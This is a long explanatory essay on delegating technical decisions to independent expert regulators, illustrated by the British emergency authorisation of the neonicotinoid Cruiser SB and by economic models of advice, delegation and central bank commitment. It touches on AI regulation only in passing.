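# Democratic accountability and expert independence in technical regulation, from EU agencies to advanced AI

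## What it means to delegate, insulate and hold to account

Unelected officials make many of the technical decisions in modern government. Medicines regulators decide which drugs may go on sale, central banks set interest rates, and competition authorities block mergers. The law often forbids ministers to tell these bodies what to decide. Defenders say they bring knowledge and steadiness to matters that elected politicians handle badly. Critics answer that voters cannot remove a regulator the way they can remove a government. Governments have argued over this since the railway age, and they face it again with advanced AI because somebody has to judge whether a powerful system is safe enough to release.

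### One pesticide, three ways to decide

Cruiser SB is a coating for sugar beet seeds. Its active ingredient, thiamethoxam, is a neonicotinoid insecticide that protects seedlings against virus yellows, a group of viruses that aphids spread. Thiamethoxam is also toxic to bees in small quantities. The EU banned its outdoor use in 2018 and Britain kept the ban after leaving, but British law still lets the government allow a banned pesticide for a short time in an emergency.

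The case for doing so rests on the losses in bad years. In 2020, with no neonicotinoid seed treatment available, the industry lost about a quarter of the national crop and some £67 million, according to the *Statement of reasons for the decision on the application for emergency authorisation* (2025) from Defra, the ministry for environment and farming. In 2019 and 2021, also without treatment, the viruses reduced growers' yields by around 0.5%. So each year somebody has to choose between protecting growers from losses like those of 2020 and keeping a persistent insecticide out of the soil.

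Suppose a minister decides alone, after hearing from farmers and beekeepers. Parliament can question the minister, and voters know whom to blame and can remove the government at the next election. But the minister may know nothing about soil chemistry, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether the decision came from evidence or lobbying.

In reality the minister had advisers. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which assesses pesticides, advised against authorisation in both 2023 and 2024, as did an expert committee on pesticides and the conservation body Natural England. Defra's chief scientific adviser gave no overall view and thought that HSE had overestimated some of the risks to bees. The minister granted authorisation both times, as the Office for Environmental Protection's *Investigation Report* (2026) recounts. Voters have the same remedies as before, but where the government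 publishes the advice, they can also see that the minister departed from it.

In October 2024, after the government changed, the conservation charity The Wildlife Trusts reminded the new minister of Labour's commitment to end the use of bee-killing pesticides (*British Sugar Neonicotinoid Derogation Application*, 2024). In January 2025 she refused the product. The election appears to have changed a technical decision, but the evidence had changed too. New soil measurements suggested that thiamethoxam breaks down more slowly than scientists had assumed. Party also does not fully explain such refusals, because Conservative ministers had turned down two similar applications in 2018 after an assessment by the expert committee, according to the government notice *Neonicotinoid products as seed treatments for sugar beets* (2018).

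Now imagine that Parliament had given the decision itself to HSE and barred ministers from overruling it. If HSE had followed its own advice, growers would have had no Cruiser SB in 2023 or 2024, whatever the government of the day wanted. Voters who disagreed would have had to elect a Parliament willing to change the statute. They would keep some lesser means, such as a lawsuit by an affected grower or a hostile hearing before a parliamentary committee, and lose the quick one. (HSE might also have decided differently from how it advised. It gave its advice knowing that somebody else would answer for the growers' losses.)

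### Delegation and discretion

To delegate is to transfer a power to decide from an elected or treaty-based authority to another body. The authority is the principal, and the body that uses the power on its behalf is the agent. In the imagined case, Parliament is the principal and HSE is the agent. HSE only advised in the real case, so the minister kept the power to decide on emergency use.

In a loose sense, all representative government is delegation, from voters to parliament, parliament to ministers, and ministers to officials. Thatcher and Stone Sweet (2002), in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, limit the term to formal acts of public law that transfer policy-making power to a body that voters do not elect and elected politicians do not directly manage. Central banks, courts and independent regulators are all such bodies.

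Any useful delegation leaves the agent some discretion, meaning room to choose among several lawful decisions. The pesticide rules, for example, require a "danger" and "special circumstances" but define neither. The minister who refused in 2025 placed the danger at the point where growers begin to spend more cash than they take in, a threshold that is not in the rules. She also applied the precautionary principle, the rule of erring toward protection when the science is uncertain. Her predecessor had concluded in 2024 that the principle did not need to be applied, as quoted in the Office for Environmental Protection's *Information Notice* (2024). The Office eventually found no breach of law on that point.

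Thatcher and Stone Sweet describe the agent's freedom as a "zone of discretion": the powers the principal has granted, minus the instruments the principal keeps for shaping or reversing what the agent does. The subtraction is figurative, since neither quantity has a unit of measurement, but it makes clear that a principal can shrink the zone either by granting fewer powers or by keeping more instruments of control. The subtraction is more complicated when the principal is several bodies, since one may be able to overturn the agent's decisions while another controls its money and a third its appointments.

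Insulation deliberately removes some of those instruments through rules that stop politicians from instructing, dismissing or defunding a body over its decisions. Enough insulation turns an agent into what the political scientist Giandomenico Majone calls a trustee, a delegate meant to hold to a goal even if the principal later wants something else. An ordinary agent, by contrast, should change course after an election if the new government wants it to.

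One institution can be both an agent and a trustee. The European Commission acts as a trustee when it enforces competition rules, because its power comes from the EU treaties, which governments can hardly ever amend. It is closer to an agent when it applies ordinary EU legislation, because the legislators can correct it by passing another law. Thatcher and Stone Sweet admit that nobody has worked out where on the scale an agent becomes a trustee.

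### Expertise is not independence

Expertise and independence are separate qualities, though people often speak of "independent experts" as if one implied the other. The chief scientific adviser in the pesticide case is an expert but works inside the ministry. The expert committee can say what it likes, but a minister can ignore it. A court is about as well insulated as a public body can be, but a judge hearing a challenge to the Cruiser SB decision might never have heard of guttation fluid, the droplets that plants secrete and through which bees may take in the chemical. A government that wants knowledge can therefore hire scientists without giving up any power, and needs a separate argument for insulating them.

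The breadth of an agency's powers is also distinct from its independence. Hanretty and Koop, in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, complain that researchers keep counting agencies as more independent because they have more powers. An agency with many powers may still use them exactly as a minister wishes, and one with few may use them freely.

They study formal independence, the independence written in law: how long the agency's head serves, who can dismiss the head, where the budget comes from, and who can overturn a decision. Actual independence is how independently the agency behaves in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, judge it by signs such as partisan appointments, political influence over the budget, and the movement of staff between the agency and politics. They also look at staff movement between the agency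 and the firms it regulates, because an agency can be free of ministers and still suffer capture, the drift toward serving the industry it is supposed to regulate.

A regulator's legal independence can differ from its actual independence. Gilardi and Maggetti present data on 16 European regulators in which legal independence explains only about 5% of the variation in actual independence from politicians. Germany's financial regulator seems to be freer in practice than on paper, while Sweden's has strong legal guarantees that seem to have little effect in practice. I would not rely on the 5% figure itself.

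With so few regulators, the data are consistent with anything from no link to a one-for-one link. The individual mismatches are better evidence, and they suggest that a statute alone does not determine how a regulator behaves.

### Accountability, and how it differs from control

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question it and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens divides the process into information, debate and judgment.

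The pesticide case went through all three. In October 2023 ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, complained to the Office for Environmental Protection, the public watchdog that checks whether the government obeys environmental law. The watchdog demanded documents and explanations from Defra. It provisionally found fault on the precautionary principle and a related duty, but changed its mind on both after Defra supplied more information, according to *Assessment process for emergency authorisations of pesticides to be updated*. In July 2026 it judged that Defra had broken the law on four other grounds, all concerning protected nature sites.

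The consequences were mild. Defra got a public finding of unlawful conduct, three recommendations and a deadline of November 2026 for a better procedure. This still meets Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires only that some consequence be possible and includes bad publicity. But the judgment came two and a half years after the last authorisation, and the watchdog stressed that it had examined the process and not the decisions.

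Openness alone would not have met the definition of accountability. Defra published its expert advice alongside the 2025 refusal, so anyone could compare the two, but readers could not compel an answer. Consultation would not have met the definition either, because accountability mostly comes after a decision. The Wildlife Trusts wrote before the minister decided, so their letter counts as participation.

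Bovens distinguishes accountability from control, although some scholars treat accountability as the principal's ability to control the agent. Control includes orders, budgets and laws that direct conduct in advance, and a minister can give an order without anyone having to explain anything. Courts and auditors hold officials to account without being their principals. An agency that no minister can instruct may therefore still be accountable to judges, auditors and parliamentary committees. However, insulation also removes some of the strongest consequences, such as dismissal and budget cuts, so these bodies have to rely on the rest.

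It also matters who is being held to account. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies Bovens's conditions to the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of medical devices that use AI, and rates accountability there as strong. Much of the evidence concerns what the agency can do to manufacturers, such as recalling a device or withdrawing its authorisation. The agency is the forum in that relationship, but it is the actor when Congress questions it. A regulator can have strong powers as a forum and still account poorly for its own conduct as an actor.

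### Two sources of legitimacy

Why should a beet grower obey a refusal that costs money? Fritz Scharpf, in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998), finds two kinds of answer in Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. A decision can earn acceptance because citizens had a say in it (input legitimacy) or because its results are good (output legitimacy). If voters chose a party that had promised to end the use of these pesticides, the refusal has a claim to input legitimacy. If an independent HSE had refused, it would have relied mainly on output legitimacy, that is, on bees surviving, growers coping and the public being better off.

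Calling a policy's results good requires specifying the public they are good for. Scharpf's own example is the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, whose interest rates might be legitimate among Germans and still cause unemployment in France, where no one had authorised the bank to do anything.

Output legitimacy is strongest where people already agree on the goal and differ only about how to reach it. That is a problem for expert bodies even within one country, because their decisions can involve weighing one goal against another. Toxicologists can estimate how much thiamethoxam a bee will take in, but toxicology can't determine how much lost farm income is acceptable to prevent a given number of bee deaths. Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni (2022) argue more generally in *Reversing delegation?* that the decisions of regulators and central banks are not merely technical, since they involve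 policy choices and leave some people richer and others poorer.

### From railways to a standard model

The usual starting point is the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the US Congress created in 1887 to regulate the railways. Its five commissioners served fixed terms, no more than three could come from one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission answered to the Interior Department until 1889, when Congress ended that arrangement. Many American regulators followed the same pattern.

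Central bank independence developed separately. The Bundesbank was legally free of government instructions from its founding in 1957, but this was unusual for decades. New Zealand gave its central bank control of monetary policy in 1989. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 made central bank independence a condition of joining the euro, and Britain gave the Bank of England control of monetary policy in 1997.

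Western European governments had long preferred ministries and state-owned monopolies to independent regulators in most fields. That changed quickly as they opened telecommunications and energy to competition, and Gilardi (2005) described independent regulators as a common institution that had spread in about fifteen years. The EU also built its own agencies, including a medicines agency in 1995 and a food safety authority in 2002. According to Gilardi and Maggetti, governments at first had to justify creating an independent regulator, but later, at least in sectors such as utilities, they needed a stronger argument for not having one.

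Politicians have complained about these bodies ever since, but up to 2022 they had rarely taken the powers back. Thatcher and colleagues found that most of the institutions they examined had kept their autonomy and that some had gained authority. Politicians who wanted to limit one often used controls they already had, as the United States did when it blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, or they did not comply.

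## Why governments let experts decide: information and commitment

Politicians set up most of the independent bodies they complain about, so they presumably expect to benefit from them. Economists have mainly offered two explanations. An expert may know things that the politician doesn't, or the politician may gain from being unable to interfere. Advocates of an agency often give both reasons, although simple models of the two lead to opposite conclusions about whom to appoint.

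### Information: the expert knows more

Suppose a minister has to set the strictness of a pesticide rule on a scale from 0 to 1. The right setting, by the minister's own values, depends on facts about soil and bees that only an expert knows. As far as the minister knows, every point on the scale is equally likely to be right. The loss is the square of the distance between the rule and the right setting, so a mistake twice as big does four times the harm. The minister knows that the expert wants a rule stricter than the right setting by a fixed amount b. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced this kind of model, and much of the later theory of delegation builds on it.

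The gap b could exist simply because toxicologists care more about bees than voters do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs*, also mentions capture and internal pressures as reasons an agency's aims diverge from its public purpose.

A minister who decides alone should choose 0.5, the middle of the scale. The error is then between 0 and 0.5, and its square averages 1/12, or about 0.083. If the expert decides instead and b = 0.1, the rule is always too strict by 0.1, so the loss is 0.1 squared, or 0.010.

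Advice is harder to work out, because the minister can't take it at face value. An expert who finds that the right setting is 0.4 but would like a rule of 0.5 has a reason to report 0.5. Knowing this, the minister would subtract 0.1 from whatever the expert reports. The expert would then add more, the minister would subtract more, and precise numbers would soon convey no information. Crawford and Sobel proved that the expert can convey only coarse information, in effect which of a few intervals contains the right setting.

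With b = 0.1, the expert can convey at most whether the right setting is below or above 0.3. The minister then chooses the middle of that interval, which is 0.15 or 0.65. The boundary has to be at 0.3 because an expert who sees exactly 0.3 wants a rule of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. An expert who sees a lower number prefers 0.15, and one who sees a higher number prefers 0.65, so neither has a reason to lie about the interval.

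The average squared error within an interval is its width squared, divided by 12. That gives 0.0075 for the short interval, which applies three-tenths of the time, and 0.0408 for the long one, which applies seven-tenths of the time. The weighted average is 37/1200, or about 0.031, as Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) calculate in *Noisy talk*. Advice therefore removes more than half of the minister's loss from deciding alone, but the remaining loss is still three times as large as the loss from letting the expert decide.

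The same steps give the losses for experts with stronger leanings:

| Who decides | b = 0.1 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister alone | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Minister, with the expert's advice | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Expert, without limits | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| Expert, up to a cap of 1 − b | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.054 |

At b = 0.3, the expert's decision gives the minister a loss of 0.3 squared, or 0.09, which is worse than the loss from the minister's own uninformed guess. Advice doesn't help either, because once b reaches 0.25 the boundary between the two intervals falls to zero and the expert can no longer give credible advice. If the minister must hand over either the whole decision or none of it, the minister should keep the power.

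Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that, in general, delegation beats advice as long as the conflict of aims is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the example, delegation stops being better when b reaches about 0.29. But if the minister already knew that the right setting lay within a range only 0.3 wide, guessing the middle of that range would give an expected loss of 0.0075, and the minister would do better to decide alone than to delegate even to the expert with b = 0.1. Other things being equal, a minister should therefore delegate more in a new and poorly understood field than in a familiar one.

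The last row of the table shows that a minister can do better than delegating all of the decision or none of it. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, proved that the best arrangement in this model lets the expert choose any rule up to 1 − b. With b = 0.3 the cap is 0.7, and it constrains the expert whenever the right setting is above 0.4. The average of the numbers between 0.4 and 1 is also 0.7, so the cap is what the minister would choose knowing only that the right setting was in that range. A statute that gives an agency free choice below a legal maximum works roughly this way.

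Dessein found that keeping a veto over an expert's proposals usually leaves a principal, such as a minister, worse off unless the conflict between their interests is extreme. An expert who expects a veto will shape each proposal to survive it, so the minister learns less from the proposal.

### Commitment: the politician cannot keep a promise

The second explanation, commitment, applies even if the expert has no special knowledge. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a government can end up with a worse policy overall by choosing the best action at every moment, because people foresee its choices and act on them.

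One of their examples is flood control. Suppose a government would prefer that nobody built on a flood plain, and it announces that it will never protect houses there. Once the houses exist, protecting them is the best choice. Builders expect this, so they build. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* gives the example of a rule against flood relief in any circumstances. Such a rule would keep builders away, but only if they believed it. Patents raise the same problem because a government that has promised inventors a monopoly will be tempted to cancel it once the invention exists.

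Emergency permission for a pesticide could work like this too. If beet growers expect a minister to allow Cruiser SB after every bad forecast, they have less reason to pay for other ways of controlling the virus, and the next emergency becomes more likely. (A government that had promised to block unsafe AI models might feel a similar pull once a popular one was ready for release.)

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, worked out the consequences for inflation. In a standard version of the model, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that firms and unions expected when they agreed wages. The output gap y, meaning the percentage by which output exceeds its sustainable level, is

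y = π − πᵉ + ε

Unexpected inflation makes labour cheaper in real terms, so firms hire more and output rises. The last term, ε, is a random shock that averages zero, such as a jump in oil prices. The government's loss is

π² + λ(y − k)²

It would like zero inflation and an output gap of k. The number λ measures how much it cares about output compared with inflation.

The government picks inflation after firms and unions have agreed wages. It raises inflation until the harm from a little more equals the benefit of the extra output, which happens where π = λ(k − y). But firms and unions predict inflation correctly on average, so the output gap, y, averages zero and inflation averages λk, which economists call the inflation bias. With λ = 0.5 and k = 4, the bias is 2 percentage points a year, with no gain in average output.

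A government can't credibly promise zero inflation, because once people believed the promise, it would do better by breaking it. In a year without shocks, the loss would be 8 if people believed the promise and the government kept it. If people believed it and the government broke it, inflation and the output gap would both be about 1.3 and the loss would fall to 5.3. Firms and unions know this, so they expect inflation of 2, and the loss ends up at 12.

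A credible commitment would remove that waste. This is a promise that others believe because the promiser has given up the means to break it. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, suggested appointing a central banker whose aims differ from society's in that they put "too large" a weight on inflation. In the example, appointing a banker with a λ of 0.1 instead of 0.5 cuts the inflation bias from 2 to 0.4.

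The drawback is that output fluctuates more under the banker. The condition π = λ(k − y) implies that surprise inflation is −λy, so the equation for the output gap becomes y = ε/(1 + λ). When the government itself sets policy, output absorbs 1/1.5 of each shock, or 67%. With the banker, it absorbs 1/1.1, or 91%. After a shock of −3, the government would let inflation rise to 3 and limit the fall in output to 2, while the banker would keep inflation below 0.7 and let output fall by 2.7.

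With these numbers, society is still better off with the banker, judged by the original loss function with λ at 0.5, unless the standard deviation of the shocks exceeds 6.6% of output, which would mean an extraordinarily unstable economy. But if k is 1 instead of 4, the threshold drops to about 1.7% and the choice is much closer. Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation, because a banker who cared about nothing else would let output absorb every shock in full.

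An unusual banker may not even be necessary. Svensson's *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* proposes giving an ordinary central bank a target below the inflation rate that society really wants. In the example, the government would appoint a banker with its own λ of 0.5 and set a target of −2. The bias of 2 would then bring average inflation to zero, and output would absorb only 67% of each shock, as before. (The bank would also miss its official target nearly every year, which might be awkward to explain.)

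Svensson's result in this form assumes that high or low output doesn't carry over from one year to the next. Herrendorf and Lockwood argue in *Rogoff's Conservative Central Banker Restored* that the inflation bias itself varies from year to year if wage-setters learn something about the coming shock before they sign wage contracts. Where an inflation target or a central banker's contract can't remove that variation, Rogoff's banker is still worth appointing.

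Both solutions work only if the government can't overrule the banker or change the target. In the recession above, output is down by 2.7 and inflation is below 0.7, so by the government's standards the banker is doing too little. If the government can order a looser policy or change the target, it will. Unions will expect this, and the bias of 2 will return. Whether independent central banks have actually lowered inflation is an empirical question.

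### Agents and trustees

In the information model, the best expert shares the minister's aims, and a difference of b between their aims reduces the minister's payoff by b squared. In the commitment model, an agent who shares the government's aims is useless, because that agent would produce the same inflation bias of 2.

In *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001), Majone distinguishes agents from trustees by why governments appoint them. He argues that governments delegate partly to reduce the work of making decisions and partly to make their long-term promises believable. To reduce its work, a government should choose an agent who shares its preferences, and keep the means to correct mistakes. If it wants its promises to be believed, it should hand the power over outright to a trustee, since a delegate who must follow the government's instructions is no more believable than the government. Majone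 compares this second arrangement to a legal trust, in which the trustee owns the property but must manage it for someone else's benefit.

The two models are easier to reconcile if the principal's aims are measured at the time of the promise. A government may promise low inflation and later, with the same people in office, be tempted to create a boom before an election. A good trustee shares the aims the government had when it made the promise. Measured against those aims, b should still be small, and a trustee with strange ideas about the purpose of the job is as bad as the information model implies.

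Nobody can observe b directly. Suppose Parliament had made HSE a trustee for the pesticide rules and HSE refused an application that the minister wanted to grant. HSE might be holding to the purpose Parliament gave it while the minister bowed to pressure from growers. Or HSE might care more about bees than Parliament intended. The refusal looks the same in both cases, and insulation protects a trustee whether or not it is faithful to its purpose.

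### Could the experts just advise?

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, accepts commitment as a reason to delegate, but not information. "The case for delegating to independent agencies cannot be expertise," he writes in *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, because expert bodies could publish advice and leave the decision to politicians.

The adviser result contradicts this, at least in theory. With b = 0.1, the minister's loss is 0.031 with advice and 0.010 with delegation. Cleverer kinds of advice barely narrow the gap. Blume and colleagues show that a small chance of the message getting garbled lowers the loss to 0.030, because it gives the expert less reason to distort. Goltsman and colleagues proved that a neutral go-between can't lower it further if the minister remains free to ignore the recommendation. More meetings between the minister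 and the expert can't get the loss below 0.030 either.

But delegation works in this model only because the minister can't overrule the expert. When the expert sets the rule at 0.5, the minister can infer that the right setting is 0.4 and will want to change it. If the law allows the change, the expert will anticipate it and choose differently, and the expert's decision becomes only advice. The gain from delegating therefore comes from commitment as well as information. Tucker could fairly claim this as support, although it would extend his argument to many technical decisions in which the politician faces nothing like the temptation to inflate.

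The adviser result also depends on the kind of decision. In the model, the minister can choose any point on a scale, but many regulators can only approve or refuse. *Accept or Reject* studies such cases and finds that when the principal has no information of their own, useful advice leads to the same outcome as delegation. This is because an adviser who can recommend only approval or refusal doesn't need to exaggerate. A minister who follows the recommendation has in effect let the expert decide, and one who would do better to ignore it is right not to delegate.

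The model also assumes that the expert already knows the answer. In Deimen and Szalay (2017), the expert chooses what to find out. An expert who will make the decision investigates whatever helps identify the policy they prefer. An expert who has to persuade a decision-maker may do better to collect information equally useful to both, because the decision-maker will discount anything else. Deimen and Szalay identify conditions under which this happens, and under those conditions taking the expert's advice is better than delegating the decision.

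Real advisers may also be more honest than the ones in the model. For an experiment in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) divided 466 people in Amsterdam into managers and workers. Only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of them both people wanted the same project, and in the fourth they wanted opposite ones. The manager could hear the worker's message and then decide, or let the worker decide, with or without limits on the options.

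Managers kept the decision in 63% to 71% of cases, depending on how often the experimenters made interests clash. When they could delegate only without limits, they kept it in 85% to 94%. Workers mostly told the truth when interests matched. When interests clashed, they usually lied, and at most 12% of their messages admitted the clash or declined to give information. In the early rounds, the experimenters imposed each arrangement in turn. Managers who received advice in those rounds still did significantly better than those who delegated when clashes were moderately common, and there was no significant difference at other frequencies.

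This doesn't refute Dessein, whose model assumes an expert biased in the same direction in every situation. In the experiment, the expert's and decision-maker's interests conflicted only in some situations, and in theory, advice can work well in such a game. The experiment may be closer to regulation, though, because a toxicologist and a minister probably agree about most chemicals and disagree about a few.

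Other scientists can also check published advice for exaggeration, an advantage that none of these models include. In Crawford and Sobel's model, nobody can check the expert's message, whereas HSE's advice on Cruiser SB came with reasons and data. So Tucker's "cannot" is too strong for decisions along a scale, such as how much of a chemical to allow in food, where a small bias makes a trustworthy adviser hard to use. It holds up fairly well for decisions to approve or refuse a product.

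Tucker doesn't think commitment justifies insulation everywhere either. Commitment problems occur throughout government, and if they were reason enough, a country could hand almost everything to bodies like the US Federal Reserve, an idea he attributes to the economist Alan Blinder. He therefore adds the conditions that the goal should have wide support across the political community, that the legislature should state it clearly enough for people to monitor whether the agency meets it, and that the agency should not make big choices about basic values or about who gains and who loses.

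Many existing regulators would fail that test. Tucker complains that the objectives of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau are too vague for the insulation it has, and he doubts that there is enough agreement on environmental policy to justify insulation. Under the same test, the decision on Cruiser SB would presumably stay with the minister.

### Popularity and blame

Maskin and Tirole (2004), in *The Politician and the Judge*, give another reason to insulate officials from elections, which applies even when the politician knows the right answer. An official who wants to be re-elected may pander, choosing what voters currently believe is right over what the official knows is right. Elections help voters remove officials with bad aims, but they also push officials with good aims toward popular but wrong choices.

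A calculation in the spirit of their model shows the trade-off. Suppose the option voters favour is right 60% of the time, 80% of officials share the public's aims, and voters won't find out who was right until after the next election. A politician who cares mainly about staying in office always picks the popular option and is right 60% of the time. An official whom voters can't remove follows their own aims, and if officials with different aims always choose wrongly, the official is right 80% of the time. If the two percentages were reversed, the public would do better with the politician.

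Maskin and Tirole conclude that unaccountable officials are most useful where voters know little about the issue, learning more is difficult, and the results take a long time to appear. Many technical decisions fit that description. But Maskin and Tirole also argue that these officials should have less discretion than elected ones and should not make the most important decisions, because voters cannot remove an unaccountable official whose aims turn out to be bad.

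Tucker's remedy might also work against pandering. If the experts publish their view and voters believe it, the right option may become popular. This depends on voters paying attention, and pandering is likely to be worst on subjects where they don't.

Politicians may also delegate so that somebody else takes the blame. Tucker argues that members of the US Congress have strong incentives to delegate without setting clear goals, and that politicians know unelected officials will have to fill the gap. A legislator can then vote for clean air or safe banks and criticise the agency when its rules cost people money.

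Experiments suggest that delegating a decision can shift the blame for it. In Bartling and Fischbacher's *Shifting the Blame* (2012), one participant could split money equally among four people, give most of it to two of them, or pass the choice to another person who would gain from the unequal split. When that person chose the unequal split, those who lost out directed most of their punishment at that person and little at the participant who had delegated the choice. A laboratory game with small sums is very different from parliamentary politics, but newspapers also tend to blame whoever signed the decision.

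Governments that delegate to shift blame should set an agency's goal differently from those with other motives. A government that wants to make a believable promise has reason to state the goal precisely, since nobody can tell whether the agency has kept a vague promise. One that wants to avoid blame would prefer a vague goal, because a precise one would reveal who chose it. But vague statutes are only weak evidence of blame-shifting, since legislators also write them when they don't know what the agency will face.

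Politicians can give an agency real independence even when their motive is cynical. A minister who can overrule an agency has to explain why she let an unpopular decision stand, so one who wants to avoid blame has a reason to give up that power. Not all ministers do so. They kept the power to decide on applications for Cruiser SB, even though these set beekeepers against beet growers year after year.

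## How independence is built and how accountability is restored

A government that insulates an agency needs rules on who appoints its head, who funds it and who can question it. People often discuss these rules as if any gain in independence reduces accountability. The US Supreme Court came close to this view in 2010 when it wrote that "the diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability," a line quoted in Richardson's *Congressional Control of Agency Expertise* (2019).

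Datla and Revesz (2013), in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, compared 81 US federal agencies on seven features, such as fixed terms and protection from dismissal, and found that no single feature was shared by every supposedly independent agency. The features also protect agencies from influence by different people. As Metzger points out in *Designing Agency Independence* (2011), how to make an agency independent depends on what it should be independent from.

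### Tools of insulation

Appointment rules restrict who can fill the top posts. A law may require relevant expertise, a balance of parties or the legislature's consent, which makes it harder to install a loyalist who lacks expertise. Politicians can still pick the most loyal of the qualified candidates, or leave the post empty. In December 2011 the US Senate blocked President Obama's nominee to run the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Opponents said they wanted a board instead of a single director, but Datla and Revesz suggest they may have aimed to disable the agency, which could not act without a head.

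Long terms help because an official who soon needs reappointment has a reason to please whoever decides on it. Staggered terms stop a new government from replacing a whole board at once. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecoms, has five members on five-year terms, and one term ends each year. On paper, a new president needs up to three years to appoint a majority. In practice it takes less, because members leave early. Between 1945 and 1970, turnover at independent agencies was twice as fast in the first year of a presidency as later on. Some members needed a push: the FCC's chairman, John Doerfer, resigned in 1960 at President Eisenhower's request while insisting that he had done nothing improper. (Very long terms have their own drawback, since members may come to depend on their staff or grow close to the industry.)

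For-cause protection allows officials to be dismissed only for stated faults such as neglect of duty, which removes the threat of being fired over an unwelcome decision. Only 23 of the 81 agencies had it in their statutes, and a ruling in June 2026 changed how far US law allows it. The protection may matter less than the legal battles over it suggest. Bloomberg Law's *Legal Debate on Agency Independence Matters, Now More Than Ever* (2025) reports that such protections have historically had little effect on how officials behave. Huq's *Removal as Political Question* (2013) argues that dismissal is a less attractive means of control than appointment, partly because presidents know too little about what their officials are doing.

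A rule can discourage dismissal without forbidding it. Some US laws require the president to give Congress reasons for removing an official. One such law helped a Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator inside the Treasury, ignore a presidential directive. *Congress's Anti-Removal Power* (2023) argues for political deterrents like these over outright bans, because both the president and Congress then face consequences for how they use their powers.

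A board with several members is harder to pressure than a single director, and it usually includes people chosen by earlier governments. But US presidents can usually demote a board's chair at will, and the chair typically controls the agency's agenda, staff and daily operations. A president can therefore influence which questions reach a vote even without a majority on the board. Letting the members elect their own chair removes this source of influence.

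Separate funding protects an agency from quiet pressure by a budget committee during the yearly budget round, but not from a majority willing to change the law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gets its money outside the normal budget process, as the American Constitution Society's *SEILA LAW LCC v. CFPB and the Persistent Myths of Presidentialism* explains. Congress still rewrote the bureau's funding formula in July 2025 and nearly halved its budget, according to AIER's *Appropriations, Ambition, and the Madisonian Constitution*.

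When an agency controls its own staff, politicians can't influence it through its employees or disable it by removing them. Protecting the director from dismissal isn't enough, because a director can do little without staff. *Testing the Independence Hypothesis* (2025) recounts that on his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump reclassified thousands of federal employees so that he could fire them more easily. His administration also moved to lay off as much as 90% of the CFPB's staff.

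A ban on instructions, like the one that protected the Bundesbank, makes it unlawful for ministers to tell an agency what to decide, but it doesn't cover hints. Rosalie Silberman, a former vice-chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, said that agencies tended to leave controversial items off the lists of planned rules they sent to the White House, because including them would cause problems. Nobody had to order this, so a ban on instructions would not have prevented it. Legislators apply pressure too. *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* (Jamison, 2026) describes members of Congress telling agency leaders, "You belong to us."

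Some agencies have had considerable freedom despite little formal protection from political control. The president can fire the head of the US Food and Drug Administration without cause, and the health secretary may overrule the agency's decisions on drugs. No secretary did so until 2011, when Kathleen Sebelius stopped the agency from allowing adolescents to buy a contraceptive pill without a prescription. The agency's reputation had made overruling it politically risky, and Sebelius faced sharp public criticism.

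### Tools of accountability

The usual tools each supply only part of what Bovens's definition requires, which is information, debate, judgment and possible consequences:

| Tool | What it supplies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate | A standard for judgment | Legislators can't foresee every case |
| Public consultation | Information and early debate | Organised groups dominate |
| Published reasons | Information | Nobody can demand a further answer |
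| Court review | Debate, judgment, consequences | Somebody has to sue |
| Legislative hearings | Debate, judgment | Legislators may lose interest |
| Audit | Information, judgment | Auditors usually can't change a decision |
| Legislative override | Consequences | It needs a new law |
| Expiry date | Debate and consequences on a fixed day | Renewal can become routine |

Several of these tools are much stronger in combination. Published reasons give judges something to review, even if they have no scientific training. As Caputo explains, a court that can't tell whether an agency reached the right answer can still check whether it considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons, not better ones invented afterwards. Consultation adds to the record that the court examines.

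Bernstein (2025) argues in *Judicial Accountability* that court review has limits too, because judges see a regulation only through one litigant's dispute and cannot track how their ruling affects everyone else. She proposes an office to follow the effects of judicial decisions, modelled on the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor. Richardson shows that legislators need such a body for agencies too, because much of what Congress knows about an agency comes from that agency's own reports, testimony and budget requests. An auditor gives Congress a second source.

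Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, finds that hearings have a sizeable effect on what agencies do, even though they look like theatre. Override is a more limited check than it may seem, at least in the United States. McCubbins, in *Abdication or Delegation?*, points out that a new law normally needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, so an agency can often protect a decision by pleasing just one of them. An expiry date on the agency's powers reverses this advantage, because the powers lapse unless all three agree to renew them.

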